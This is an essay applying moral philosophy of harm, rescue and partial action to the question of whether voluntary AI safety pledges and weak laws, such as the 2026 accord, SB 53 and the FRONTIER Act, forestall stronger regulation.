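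In a later reply, *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Klocksiem separates the existence of harm from responsibility for it. He accepts that Robin suffers a harm but denies that Batman does harm to him, because Batman is passive and breaks no obligation. On this view, a company that forestalls a rule does harm to the 80 only if it contributes significantly to their loss or breaks an obligation to them.

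Carlson and colleagues object that if a person's act is a harm to someone, then that person has done harm, just as anyone who performs a kick has kicked. The reply also doesn't help with the second golf case, because Batman obviously causes Robin to own the slightly worse clubs, and so on Klocksiem's principles he still does harm to Robin.

The objection is strongest when the lost benefit would have come from the same person who failed to provide it. Suppose instead that Batman leaves the clubs on Robin's porch and the Joker takes them before Robin opens the door. Few people would say that the Joker merely failed to benefit Robin. A company that forestalls a law is more like the Joker than like Batman, because the legislature was going to provide the protection. But the company does something useful and the legislature then changes its mind, whereas the Joker takes the clubs himself.

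### When the rule would have failed anyway

The counterfactual account also has trouble when something else would have caused the same loss. In an example by the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, watches, ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. If Victor would have died at the same moment anyway, the shot didn't leave him worse off, so the account implies that it didn't harm him, which is very hard to believe. Woollard (2024) concludes in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that people can do harm even when their behaviour makes no difference to whether the harm occurs.

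Suppose a pledge leads the deciding senator to drop a bill that the president would have vetoed, with no prospect of an override. The 80 are no worse off for the pledge, since the rule was never going to protect them. It seems more reasonable to deny that the pledge harmed them than to deny that Sassan harmed Victor, because the pledge affects the 80 only through the rule, whereas Sassan shot Victor.

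Feinberg discusses a real case that falls between these two. A boy was falling to his death when he touched a live wire that an electric company had negligently left exposed, and it killed him instantly. Feinberg thinks the company harmed the boy, but the harm is much less serious because it left him worse off for only about a second. Similarly, if a pledge stops a bill that the courts would have struck down after a year in force, people lose at most that year of protection.

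The excuse that a rule would have failed anyway is much weaker when the same company would have made it fail. Suppose that if the company hadn't signed the pledge, it would have spent heavily on lobbying, defeated the bill and protected nobody, so all 100 people would have died. On the counterfactual account, the pledge harms none of them and benefits the 20 it saves, so the company gets credit for not doing something worse.

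Some defenders of the account accept verdicts like this because the act was the only thing preventing a greater loss. That would be a fair answer if the company had to choose between pledging and lobbying, but it could also have left the bill alone.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- Feinberg suggests comparing the victim's position with what it would have been if the agent had acted as they should. If the company ought to have left the bill alone, its pledge harms the 80. But then people have to agree on what the company owed the public before they can say whether it harmed anyone, and someone who thinks that lobbying is legitimate will get a different answer.
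- Neil Feit allows events to harm someone together when neither does so alone. This works well for the veto, since the 80 would have had the rule if there had been neither a pledge nor a hostile president. It works less well when the company was its own backup. The company's determination to avoid the rule explains both the pledge and the lobbying it would have done, and without that determination the rule would have passed. So the determination alone does the harm, and the pledge drops out.
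- Nathan Hanna would ask what would have happened if the company hadn't acted on that aim at all. The rule would have passed, so the pledge is a harm. But suppose the company would then have fought the bill for an unrelated reason, such as pleasing the president. The pledge would no longer count as a harm, although nothing would have changed for the 80.
- Daniel Immerman's "worse than nothing" account compares the act with the agent doing nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that it fails when an agent does several things at once. For example, a company might sign a pledge that nobody notices while its lobbyists defeat the bill. If it had done nothing, the bill would have passed, so even the unnoticed pledge might count as a harm.

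*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes all these difficulties to judging every act by the same test, and proposes comparing only the alternatives that matter to the person affected. No proposed fix has general support, but the examples suggest checking in practice whether the obstacle that would have stopped the stronger rule anyway was independent of whoever took the partial measure.

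By that test, President Trump's opposition to new AI rules helps excuse the six companies that signed the accord, as long as they didn't encourage his opposition, but it doesn't excuse Trump.

### Other accounts of harm

Some philosophers reject the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On a historical account, as MIT OpenCourseWare defines it, an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this account.

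On a historical account, the measure didn't harm the 80 by stopping the bill, because they were alive and exposed to the danger before the company acted, and the measure left them exactly as exposed. If the rule had already been in force, replacing it with a weaker law would have harmed them by taking away protection they had.

That line seems too sharp, since people can lose as much from a bill's defeat the day before it would have taken effect as from its repeal the day after. A defender of the historical account could count good prospects as part of a person's earlier position. The 80 would then be worse off than they were, because they had a rule on the way on Monday and none on Tuesday. But this removes most of the difference between the historical and counterfactual accounts.

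A third approach defines harm without comparing a person's state to an alternative. Seana Shiffrin developed it while writing about wrongful life suits, in which children seek damages for burdens that result from their own creation. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she considers the moral significance of imposing conditions on people without their consent when those conditions bring both serious harms and benefits. Rabenberg's *Harm* explains Shiffrin's view that a harm is a state that clashes severely with a person's will. On this view, being crushed, ill or in pain is a harm, whatever the alternative was.

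On this view, the 80 suffer a harm even if no rule was ever possible. Whether the measure harmed them is a separate question, because the danger put them in that state and the measure affected only whether anyone helped them.

On Matthew Hanser's 2008 account, harm is an event, the loss of a good such as life or sight. The 80 who die are clearly harmed. The bill's defeat isn't a loss of this basic kind, because they never had the rule's protection. So again, the measure harms them only if it helps bring about their deaths in the right way.

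| Account | Does the measure harm the 80? | Does it harm the 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse off than they would have been | Yes | No |
| Worse off than before | No, unless the rule already protected them or prospects count | No |
| In a bad state | Only if stopping the rule counts as putting them there | No |
| Loss of a good | Only if stopping the rule counts as causing the loss | No |

*A Simple Analysis of Harm* defends another view, that an event harms someone if it has a negative influence on their well-being. Bradley goes further, concluding that moral philosophers should give up the concept of harm and use clearer ones. Philosophers who follow him could still say that the 80 would have survived under the rule, without using the word "harm".

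None of the accounts in the table implies that the measure harms the 20. For the 80, the bad-state and loss accounts both leave open whether preventing people's rescue can harm them.

### Blocking a rescue

*Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (McMahan, 1993) discusses people who remove life-saving help. In one case, someone leaps from a burning building, and an enemy takes away the net that a firefighter has put underneath. The enemy never touches the victim, but most people would say he killed them. In another case, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save lives in a poor village. You find out and phone to stop him, which looks more like letting people die.

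According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan holds that someone who withdraws help merely allows harm if they provided the help themselves and it either still needs their effort or isn't working yet. They do harm if someone else provided the help, or if it is already working and needs nothing more from them.

By this test, a senator who drops her own bill before it passes merely allows the 80 to die, because the help was hers and hadn't started to work. A company that sabotaged the same bill would do harm, because the help wasn't the company's to withdraw. But a partial measure usually gives the senator a reason to drop the bill, rather than sabotaging it.

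Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and a lifeguard sets out to reach her. A bystander throws the swimmer a weak float and she grabs it. The lifeguard sees this, assumes she is safe and turns back. A few minutes later the float gives way and she drowns.

On the counterfactual account, throwing the float harmed the swimmer, because the lifeguard would have saved her. If no lifeguard had been coming, the same throw would have harmed nobody and given her a few more minutes. If there had been two swimmers and the float had held, one would have lived and the other drowned. This is a smaller version of the case of the 20 and the 80, and only the swimmer without the float has a complaint.

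Whether the bystander did harm, as McMahan's enemy did, depends partly on how he affected the lifeguard. If he had held her back by the arm, he would have stopped the rescue himself. If he had shouted that the swimmer was safe, knowing the float leaked, she would have made her own decision, but on false information from him. In the original case he says nothing, and the lifeguard could have looked more carefully. An AI company that publishes an accurate account of a modest safeguard is roughly like the silent bystander, and one that exaggerates the safeguard is closer to the bystander who shouts.

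The swimmer's claim to the lifeguard's help may matter too. The bystander's act leads to the drowning through an absence, because the lifeguard never arrives. On Woollard's account, someone whose act leads to harm through an absence usually counts as merely allowing it, unless the missing thing is a barrier that belonged to the victim. A lifeguard on duty owes the swimmer a rescue. If that duty is enough to make the rescue belong to the swimmer, a bystander who turns the lifeguard back does harm, though he might not if he turned back a passing stranger.

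Others reach similar conclusions by different arguments. Hanser treats "preventing people from being saved" as a separate category. He thinks it is morally like letting people die if the resources they need belong to the person preventing the rescue, and worse if they don't. Timothy Hall also thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource.

This raises the question of whether people have a claim to a law that the legislature hasn't passed. Someone who thinks governments owe their citizens protection from catastrophe may say people do. Senator Cruz, who thought Warner's bill gave a safety board too much power, would presumably say nobody had a claim to that bill. So people who disagree about the merits of a rule may also disagree about whether stopping it can do harm, even if they agree on what happened.

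Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also treat removing a barrier as a third category, which they call enabling harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. The bystander can avoid most of the risk very easily, by shouting to the lifeguard to keep coming.

These distinctions can seem irrelevant to the person who drowns. McMahan himself doubted that how an agent brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome. The 80 lose just as much whether the company did harm, enabled it or allowed it. The classification does affect what others may demand of the company and how much it should have given up to avoid the result.

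### When the rule was only likely

So far the rule was certain to pass if nobody took the partial measure. Now suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that it had a 30% chance of passing, which the measure cuts to 10%. The measure then raises the risk of death from 70% to 90% for each of the 80 and lowers it from 70% to zero for each of the 20. Unlike in the original case, the 20 benefit, because the rule might not have saved them.

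These figures assume that the measure protects 20 particular people completely. If it instead gave each of the 100 a 20% chance of survival, each person's risk of death would rise from 70% to 72%. The expected number of deaths is the same under both assumptions, but under the second, everybody is slightly worse off.

AI safeguards against a general catastrophe are mostly of the second kind, since nobody can say in advance whom a safety test will save. If such a measure makes people worse off overall, it probably makes nearly everyone a little worse off rather than creating a distinct group of victims.

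It is unclear whether raising someone's risk of death is itself a harm. If it is, the measure harms the 80 as soon as it makes the rule less likely, even if the rule later passes and they live long lives, which seems strange. But if only the death counts as a harm, nobody can tell which deaths the measure caused.

Suppose the rule fails and one of the 80 dies. The rule had a 90% chance of failing with the measure and a 70% chance without it. If the measure only ever hurt the rule's chances, it made the difference in 20 of every 90 cases in which the rule fails. The chance that this person would have lived without the measure is therefore about 22%. Their family would lose an ordinary civil case, because they would have to show that the measure probably caused the death.

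It may be better to treat the raised risk as a reason not to take the measure, and to reserve the word "harm" for any loss that follows. The people exposed to the risk could then still object before the loss occurs, when objecting might help prevent it. Risk already has a place in the debate about doing and allowing harm. Charlotte Unruh, for instance, thinks that whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it depends partly on whether the action increases anyone's risk in advance.

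### People who are not yet born

A long delay creates another difficulty. If a rule passes thirty years late, people will meet different partners and have children at different times than if it had passed earlier, so different people will be born.

Someone born in 2060 might live with lasting damage that an earlier rule would have prevented. If she would never have existed had the rule passed on time, and her life is worth living, then the delay didn't make her worse off, so on the counterfactual account it didn't harm her. In *Wrongful Life*, McMahan (1997) credits Derek Parfit with naming this the non-identity problem and illustrates it with a doctor whose negligent screening leads to the birth of a child with a disability. With proper screening, the parents would have had a different child.

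Gardner (2014) illustrates how strange this is with two cases. Alice makes a child, Alex, worse off by causing him poor health when he would otherwise have been healthy. Barbara selects an embryo that will have poor health, and it becomes Billy. She doesn't leave Billy worse off, since he wouldn't exist without her choice.

An account of harm based on bad states avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the person would otherwise have fared. On this account, the person born in 2060 is harmed if her condition is bad enough. Wayne Sumner suggested a different option to Feinberg, that a child could be worse off than the child who would have existed instead. Feinberg found this attractive but thought it departed sharply from what people normally mean by harming someone.

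Feng, in *A Rights-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, quotes Parfit's principle that, when the same number of people would live either way, it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. On that principle, delaying a stronger rule can be bad even if it harms no one.

The non-identity problem affects only people conceived after the rule should have passed. Anyone already alive when the legislature drops the rule can make the ordinary complaint that they would have been better off with it. If the danger is a few years away, almost everyone it threatens is already alive.

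## Can doing a little be worse conduct than doing nothing?

An agent might act wrongly by taking a partial measure even if doing nothing would have been permissible. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) raises this possibility with a case about rescue. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child or save both. Saving one would cost you both your arms, and saving both would cost you no more than that. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out Horton's puzzle as three claims:

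1. It is permissible to do nothing.
2. It is wrong to save only one child.
3. You ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

You may do nothing because losing both arms is a great sacrifice. Saving only one child seems wrong because you could have saved the other without any further sacrifice. Horton's third claim then seems to follow, on the principle that people should do something permissible rather than something wrong. But suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other. It is hard to believe that you should therefore let both die.

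A critic who says a company should have done nothing rather than sign such a weak pledge is making a claim like the third one.

### Ways out of the puzzle

Horton's solution is that doing nothing is permissible only if you aren't willing to save either child. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use your arms as an excuse for leaving the other. You ought to save both, and if you won't, you ought to save one. By the same reasoning, a company that has agreed to pay for outside audits can't cite the cost of auditing to justify choosing a bad auditor.

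Pummer sees two difficulties with Horton's view. First, if everyone who is willing to make a sacrifice is obliged to make it, nobody who makes one goes beyond their duty. Second, the view seems to give selfish people fewer duties. Suppose two people both keep their arms and let the children die, one after agonising over the sacrifice and the other without ever considering it. On Horton's view, only the first did wrong, because only the first was willing to help.

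Pummer accepts that you may do nothing and that saving only one child is wrong, but he rejects the principle used to derive the third claim from these two. In his counterexample, one button saves 100 children, and another saves the same 100 and a different child's foot. Pressing either button means you die in agony, so you may refuse to press either. Pressing the first seems wrong, since pressing the second would be no worse for you. But it would be absurd to say that someone who won't press the second button ought to let 100 children die. Pummer concludes that if you are not going to do the best thing, you may do the next best thing or nothing.

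This permission is narrow. Suppose you could save one, two or three children with the same sacrifice. If you won't save all three, you may save two or none, but not one. Similarly, a company that has ruled out the strongest measure would not be free to choose a weaker one if a better remaining option required the same sacrifice.

Others deny that it is wrong to save only one child. *Something Is Okay!* argues that it is permissible to help others partly without helping them fully. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, compares the puzzle with one about sweatshop wages, which may be wrong to pay even though the worker benefits from the job.

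### When the stronger option costs more

The puzzle depends on the assumption that the better option requires no more sacrifice than the lesser one. Pummer relied on a similar premise in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016) to argue that it is often wrong to give to a less effective charity, even if it would not have been wrong to give nothing.

An AI company's stronger options usually do require more sacrifice. For example, an auditor with the power to block a release could delay a product by months. If saving the second child meant losing your legs as well as your arms, saving only one would be heroic, and nobody would say you should have saved neither.

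Cases are harder when the extra cost is small. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a measure that saves 20 people, far more than anyone could demand of it, and could save another 80 by spending $1 million more. *Supererogation and Optimisation* (Barry and Lazar, 2024) discusses a view called Symmetry, which says that if the company would have to spend $1 million to save 80 people when nothing else was at stake, it must also spend the extra $1 million here. A rival view, Disconnection, denies that a company must make the most of a sacrifice that already goes beyond duty.

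Some choices have the same upfront price but different total costs. Two auditors may charge the same fee, but the more thorough one is likely to find more problems that the company then has to pay to fix.

A company may also lack the bystander's permission to do nothing, because training a dangerous model helps to create the danger, whereas the bystander had no part in making the building unsafe. If the company is obliged to take the strongest measure, doing nothing is also wrong, and the argument for preferring nothing to a little doesn't apply. Pummer notes that someone who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently, although they ought not to murder at all. Similarly, a company that won't do everything it should would normally be obliged to do the next best thing.

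### When saving one child turns the rescuers back

In Horton's case, the second child dies whether you save one child or none. Suppose instead that a fire crew is coming to save both children but will turn back if it sees you carry one out. Both children will live if you do nothing, but one will die if you save only the other, so someone who won't save both should now save neither.

If the crew has less than a 50% chance of arriving in time, it is better to save one person. So a critic who would prefer that a company do nothing needs to show that the pledge is likely to stop someone else from doing more, not just that it does too little.

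Pummer allows for another way that doing a little could be worse than doing nothing. Suppose you give up both your arms to save a stranger's left arm, when the same sacrifice could also have saved a child's life. Ignoring that child might be so disrespectful that it would have been better to do nothing. A company that advertised a trivial safeguard while ignoring a grave danger it could have removed at the same cost might deserve similar criticism.

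### A first step without the second

Some partial measures are worth taking only if a further step follows. Philosophers discuss this problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Goldman introduced the case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter took it up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk.

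| What the professor does | What happens to the student |
|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews the paper | Gets a first-rate job offer |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer |
| Agrees and never reviews it | Gets no offer |

The professor could agree and then do the review. But if she agreed, she would in fact never do it.

Actualists think she ought to decline, because they judge an option by what would happen if the agent took it, including what she would do next. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her, even if she wouldn't follow through.

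Suppose the best thing a company could do is adopt voluntary audits and then support a law that makes audits compulsory. But it would lose interest once it had adopted the audits, and voluntary audits alone would leave people worse off than no audits. An actualist would say that the company should not adopt them, given what it would do afterwards. A possibilist would say that it should, because adopting them is part of the best thing it could do.

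Timmerman and Zakhem (2021), in *Sweatshops and Free Action*, find that influential arguments in business ethics depend on such assumptions. For example, how we judge a factory's low wages depends on whether we compare them with what the owner could pay or with what the owner would do if low wages were not an option.

Possibilism can oblige people to take a step that leads to disaster. In *What's wrong with possibilism*, Woodard imagines someone who could agree to help at a charity event but would not turn up, causing the charity to close and doing enormous harm. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should agree. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't turn up. They can also accept that a friend should advise him to decline, because the friend's duty is to give the advice with the best results. On either view, therefore,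 a campaigner who expects a company to stop at a pledge could advise it not to sign.

The usual complaint about actualism is that it lets people off too easily. The company in the example escapes a duty to adopt audits only because it would not support the law afterwards. Jackson and Pargetter's version also implies both that Procrastinate ought to decline and that she ought to agree and write the review, and she can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that if she did agree and write, it would be false that she would fail to write after agreeing, so she would have no obligation to decline.

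Often nobody knows what the agent would do later. *Probabilism* proposes a third view for agents whose future choices are still open. How likely the agent is to follow through clearly matters. Suppose a first-rate job is worth 100 to the student, a second-rate job 60 and no job 0. Then it is better for the student, on average, that the professor agrees to do the review only if she is more than 60% likely to do it.

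### When the next step belongs to legislators

If a measure's effect depends on how legislators respond, actualists and possibilists both judge it by how they would actually respond. Woodard explains that both views judge an act by what other people would do, and differ only about the agent's own later choices. In his example, Smith can take a first step that would have the best result if Jones then did his part. Jones could do his part but wouldn't, so the result would be worse than if Smith had done nothing. On both views, Smith should not take the step.

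If a pledge would lead senators to drop a bill, a possibilist can't dismiss this by saying that the senators could still pass it. Possibilists and actualists would both count the dropped bill against the pledge. If senators would instead use the pledge as a model for a law, both would count that in its favour.

A company might say that it has done its part and that legislators should do theirs. Rule consequentialism offers more support for this defence. It holds that people should follow the rules that would have the best results, which may require Smith to act even if Jones won't. But Woodard points out that the leading versions make exceptions when the stakes are very high, and the case for strict rules on frontier AI rests largely on the stakes being that high.

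When a legislature passes a weak law, it matters who counts as the agent. If Congress is a single agent, it is in Professor Procrastinate's position, and a possibilist could say that it ought to pass the weak law as a first step even if it would never take the second. But when one senator decides how to vote, other people will cast most of the later votes, so she should try to predict them. It is also hard to justify treating Congress as the same agent after an election has replaced many members.

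### Responsibility for other people's decisions

A company that predicts its pledge will make legislators relax is not necessarily the only one to blame if they do, because senators and voters can read the pledge and still demand a law.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that a second person's free, informed and deliberate act can break the causal link between the first person's conduct and the harm. If a painter leaves a ladder out and a burglar climbs it, the burglar causes the theft. But they treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate kind of connection, and a person who tricks or persuades someone else into doing harm can still be responsible for it. A pledge usually works in this second way, by giving legislators a reason to wait.

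If a senator decides against stronger regulation, the company is more to blame for the result if it exaggerated what its own safety measure does. It is then like a bystander who shouts to the lifeguard that a drowning swimmer is safe. Voters have a better excuse than senators for believing the exaggeration, because nobody expects voters to study the text of an accord.

One party's blame also doesn't reduce another's. A company that misled a senator is no less to blame for doing so, even if she deserves full blame for neglecting her job.

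It is more reasonable to expect people to take easy precautions against the reactions they can foresee than to blame them for every one. Blaming them for every one would mean blaming a food bank when a government used its existence as an excuse to cut benefits. The food bank can say publicly that it is no substitute for benefits, and an AI company can say that its pledge is no substitute for a law. Such statements might help, since support for the tax in the carbon tax experiments recovered when people learned how little the nudge would do.

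### Four companies and one pledge

In the earlier example, the pledge saves 20 people but prevents a rule that would have saved 80 others. Four companies might sign it with different aims and expectations.

One company signs in order to stop the rule. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a serious harm as an end or a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. This company intends to deprive people of the rule, but the deaths of the 80 are a side effect, so the doctrine's stricter standard doesn't apply to them. The company wants to avoid the cost of complying, and would be glad if the danger turned out to be imaginary. T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), argues that intentions usually matter less to whether an act is permissible than to what the act reveals about the person. On his view, this company's signing might be no less permissible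 than that of a company with better reasons, but people could still think worse of it.

A company that makes a safety pledge in order to stop a rule will look for another way to stop it if the pledge fails to satisfy legislators. It also has a reason to choose a measure that sounds reassuring over one that works. But wanting to stop a rule isn't always blameworthy, because someone may sincerely believe that the rule would do more harm than good. Whether they are to blame then depends on how carefully they reached that belief, especially if they profit from it.

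Another company signs the pledge to save the 20, expecting and accepting that legislators will drop the rule. Its good intention is a weak defence if the rule would otherwise have been certain to pass, because the company knowingly left 80 people without protection. It has a much better defence if the rule had only a 10% chance of passing, because the pledge then saves more people on average than waiting for the rule would have.

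A company that never considers how legislators will react is to blame only if it should have done so. Lawyers were already suggesting in 2023 that AI commitments might forestall regulation, so a large developer with a policy team has little excuse for not considering it. But experiments on other issues have produced conflicting results, and a company could think hard about the question and still make an honest mistake, though the 80 would lose just as much.

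The last company expects the reaction and campaigns for the rule while signing the pledge. Campaigning can change the outcome as well as the blame. Suppose the rule has a 30% chance of passing without the pledge and a 10% chance with it, and the campaign raises that 10% to 15%. The pledge and campaign together then save 32 people on average, compared with 30 if the company does neither.

But the company could have campaigned without signing. If that would have raised the rule's chance from 30% to 35%, it would have saved 35 people on average, 3 more than signing and campaigning together. The campaign makes up for this difference only if the pledge makes it more persuasive, perhaps because the company is already doing what it wants the law to require. A company that signs now and plans to campaign later may never do so, like Professor Procrastinate, so it has good reason to start campaigning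 before it signs.

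## How can a genuine step be told from a forestalling one?

People argued about partial measures long before AI. In *Reform or Revolution* (1900), Rosa Luxemburg attacked Eduard Bernstein, a fellow German Social Democrat who thought trade unions and gradual legislation could transform capitalism without a revolution. Luxemburg supported reforms, because campaigning for them taught workers to organise. But she argued that people who chose reform instead of revolution had chosen a different goal, not just a slower way to reach the same one.

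On this view, the same law on working hours could be a step or a substitute, depending on whether the people who won it still wanted more. That test is useful for campaigners, but less useful for a pledge that companies write themselves, since nobody who wanted a stronger rule won it.

The French philosopher André Gorz paid more attention to the content of the reform. In *Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964, he contrasted reforms that stay within the limits of the existing system with "non-reformist reforms", which start from what people need and shift power towards them. He admitted that the demand alone doesn't show which kind of reform it is. A campaign for 500,000 new homes a year might lead the state to take over land and build on it, or to guarantee private builders' profits with taxpayers' money. A demand for mandatory audits is similarly ambiguous, since a developer could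 choose and pay a friendly auditor, or a government could license auditors and remove the bad ones.

A more recent standard comes from US foreign-investment agreements, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire, a former negotiator applied it to the September accord and found promising ideas, but nothing that changed the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. The standard is good for identifying weak measures, but it doesn't cover a measure's effect on later rules. For example, a federal law with strict audits and a permanent ceiling on state laws could meet all four requirements.

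Seven questions cover more of the ground:

1. Does the measure leave room for stricter rules?
2. Does it expire or come up for review?
3. Does it change what companies already did?
4. Could an outsider detect failure?
5. Does it build capacity that a later rule needs, such as auditors and incident reports?
6. Do its sponsors support the stronger rule or fight it?
7. Was a stronger rule within reach at the time?

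### Room for more, and a date to come back

Legal room for stricter rules is the easiest of these to check, because it depends on the measure's text. It matters because a legal ceiling blocks stricter rules even if everyone still wants them. But this test doesn't show whether a measure leaves political room for those rules. No voluntary pledge bars a law, so every pledge passes, even one that persuades the whole Senate to stop pursuing legislation.

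People who want to replace a weak law with a stronger one need a majority to do so. If the weak law has an expiry date, its supporters also need a majority to renew it. It also matters which provisions expire. If a bill's audit duties ended on the same day as its limit on how strict state laws can be, companies might be happy to let both lapse.

Reviews are weaker than expiry dates, and some can only loosen a law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department review its rules for safety frameworks at least once a year, but the department's review of the size thresholds, held every two years, could only release developers from the law. A review also gives opponents another chance to weaken a rule, so a measure that is already strong may be safer without one.

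### What changes, and who can see it

If a measure only describes what companies already do, it adds almost no protection to offset a lower chance of a stronger rule. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, claims that every signer of the September accord already operated all four of the accord's layers. It cites no sources and may be overstating this, but nobody outside the companies has a full record of what they did before the accord.

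This test can be unfair to a law that makes existing practice compulsory. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then officially dropped that commitment in 2025. A 2018 law that only held Google to its commitment would have changed nothing that year, but it would have mattered a good deal once Google wanted to drop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument for California's SB 53, praising it for "making many of these voluntary commitments mandatory", according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*.

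Outsiders need to be able to detect failure because a broken promise can't lead to a law if nobody knows about it. The accord leaves audit results unpublished. It also doesn't specify what makes an auditor qualified or independent, or what the board committee should do when an auditor finds a serious problem, as the National Law Review points out. The FRONTIER Act would do much better, since it would require large developers to publish a redacted version of each yearly audit and to publish a justification within 30 days of significantly changing their safety frameworks. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it dropped its pause pledge.

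Judging safety measures by their visibility can distort companies' priorities, though. A company that expects outsiders to count its published reports may assign its best people to write them. Some of the most important safeguards, such as those that protect model weights from theft, also work better if the details stay secret.

The best reason to think of a weak measure as a first step is that it can build the capacity for a stronger one. A later rule may need trained auditors and a record of past incidents, and it is easier to write with legal language that has already passed a legislature. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act borrowed from state laws, though it changed the definition of a critical safety incident and the structure of the penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

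But auditors who depend on developers' fees may lobby to keep the weak scheme that pays them. The FRONTIER Act contains some defences against this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Congress would also receive a yearly report on whether verifiers remain independent. None of these measures is in place yet, so nobody knows how well they would work.

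### Who is behind it, and what else was possible

A sponsor's position on the stronger rule helps predict how they will use the partial one. A supporter of the stronger rule will cite the partial measure as proof that the stronger rule can work, while an opponent will cite it as proof that the stronger rule is unnecessary. A company can say it supports regulation in general while opposing each specific bill, so its statements need to be checked against what it lobbied for.

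The most important question is whether a stronger rule was achievable, because a partial measure can't forestall a rule that had no chance of passing. It is also the hardest question to answer. A pessimistic answer can be self-fulfilling, since campaigners who decide a rule is hopeless will stop working for it.

Whether a measure is a genuine step or a forestalling one can change with political conditions. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Several of those states may now be able to pass strict AI laws. A federal ceiling would therefore probably harm people more in 2027 than it would have in July, when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it.

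### Five measures

The answers depend on which stronger rule each measure might have forestalled, so the table names one for each. The last two columns describe what two versions of a bill would do, and nobody has yet had to comply with either.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (ceiling) | FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
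| Stronger rule | Binding federal duties to test and report | Warner's bill | A law like SB 1047 | Stricter state laws | Government review before release |
| Room for stricter rules? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in cities and counties | No, for states, on audits, incident reports and catastrophic-risk transparency | Yes |
| Expiry or review? | No date; meant to last until regulation | No | Yearly review of key definitions | No expiry; yearly review of framework rules | Unknown |
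| Changes conduct? | Unknown | Unknown, probably little | Somewhat | Probably a lot | Probably a lot |
| Failure visible? | Partly | Hardly | Partly | Mostly | Probably |
| Builds capacity? | Some | Perhaps auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsors back the stronger rule? | White House did; companies split | Trump opposed new rules; companies unclear | Author did; governor had vetoed it | No, though Trahan later changed course | Unknown |
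| Within reach? | By executive order, yes; by statute, unknown | Not in 2026; unknown for 2027 | Probably not under Newsom | Yes, in some states | Unknown |

Of the measures already in force, SB 53 looks most like a genuine step, partly because the stronger bill had already failed and there was less left to forestall. SB 53 does bar new local rules about catastrophic risk, but this is unlikely to matter much because few cities would regulate frontier developers on their own.

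Adding up the favourable answers would be a mistake. The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains much more than the accord and does better on most rows, but it would also stop other states from copying Illinois' audits, which they could otherwise plausibly do within a year or two. The accord fails more tests but probably does less damage, because there was almost no stronger federal rule for it to displace when the companies signed it.

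Some of the unknowns are temporary. If a signer publishes an outside audit in 2027, people can compare it with what the company disclosed before the accord. The floor column is based on a summary of Trahan's bill, and the full text could fill in the review row or contradict another row.

### What the companies lobbied for

The California bills are useful for comparing companies' statements with their lobbying, because companies had to take positions on specific text. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. It also wanted the state to penalise developers after a catastrophe, taking into account the quality of their safety plans, rather than enforce standards before any harm had happened.

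Legislators removed the agency from the bill and limited when the state could sue before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. The same day, OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it, arguing that the federal government should set rules for frontier AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

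Anthropic's letter can look like help or sabotage. The amendments may have made the bill easier to pass, but they also removed some of the state's power to act before a disaster, when action would do the most good. Amodei's later letter was more favourable than anything OpenAI, Google or Meta offered. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so its supporters accepted a weaker text and got no law. Anthropic stopped short of an unqualified endorsement, and it is hard to know whether one would have changed his mind.

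The following year, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, according to Biometric Update, while trade groups warned that the bill would drive investment out of the state. Amodei also argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He proposed a federal transparency standard that, once in place, could override state rules, so he objected to blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them.

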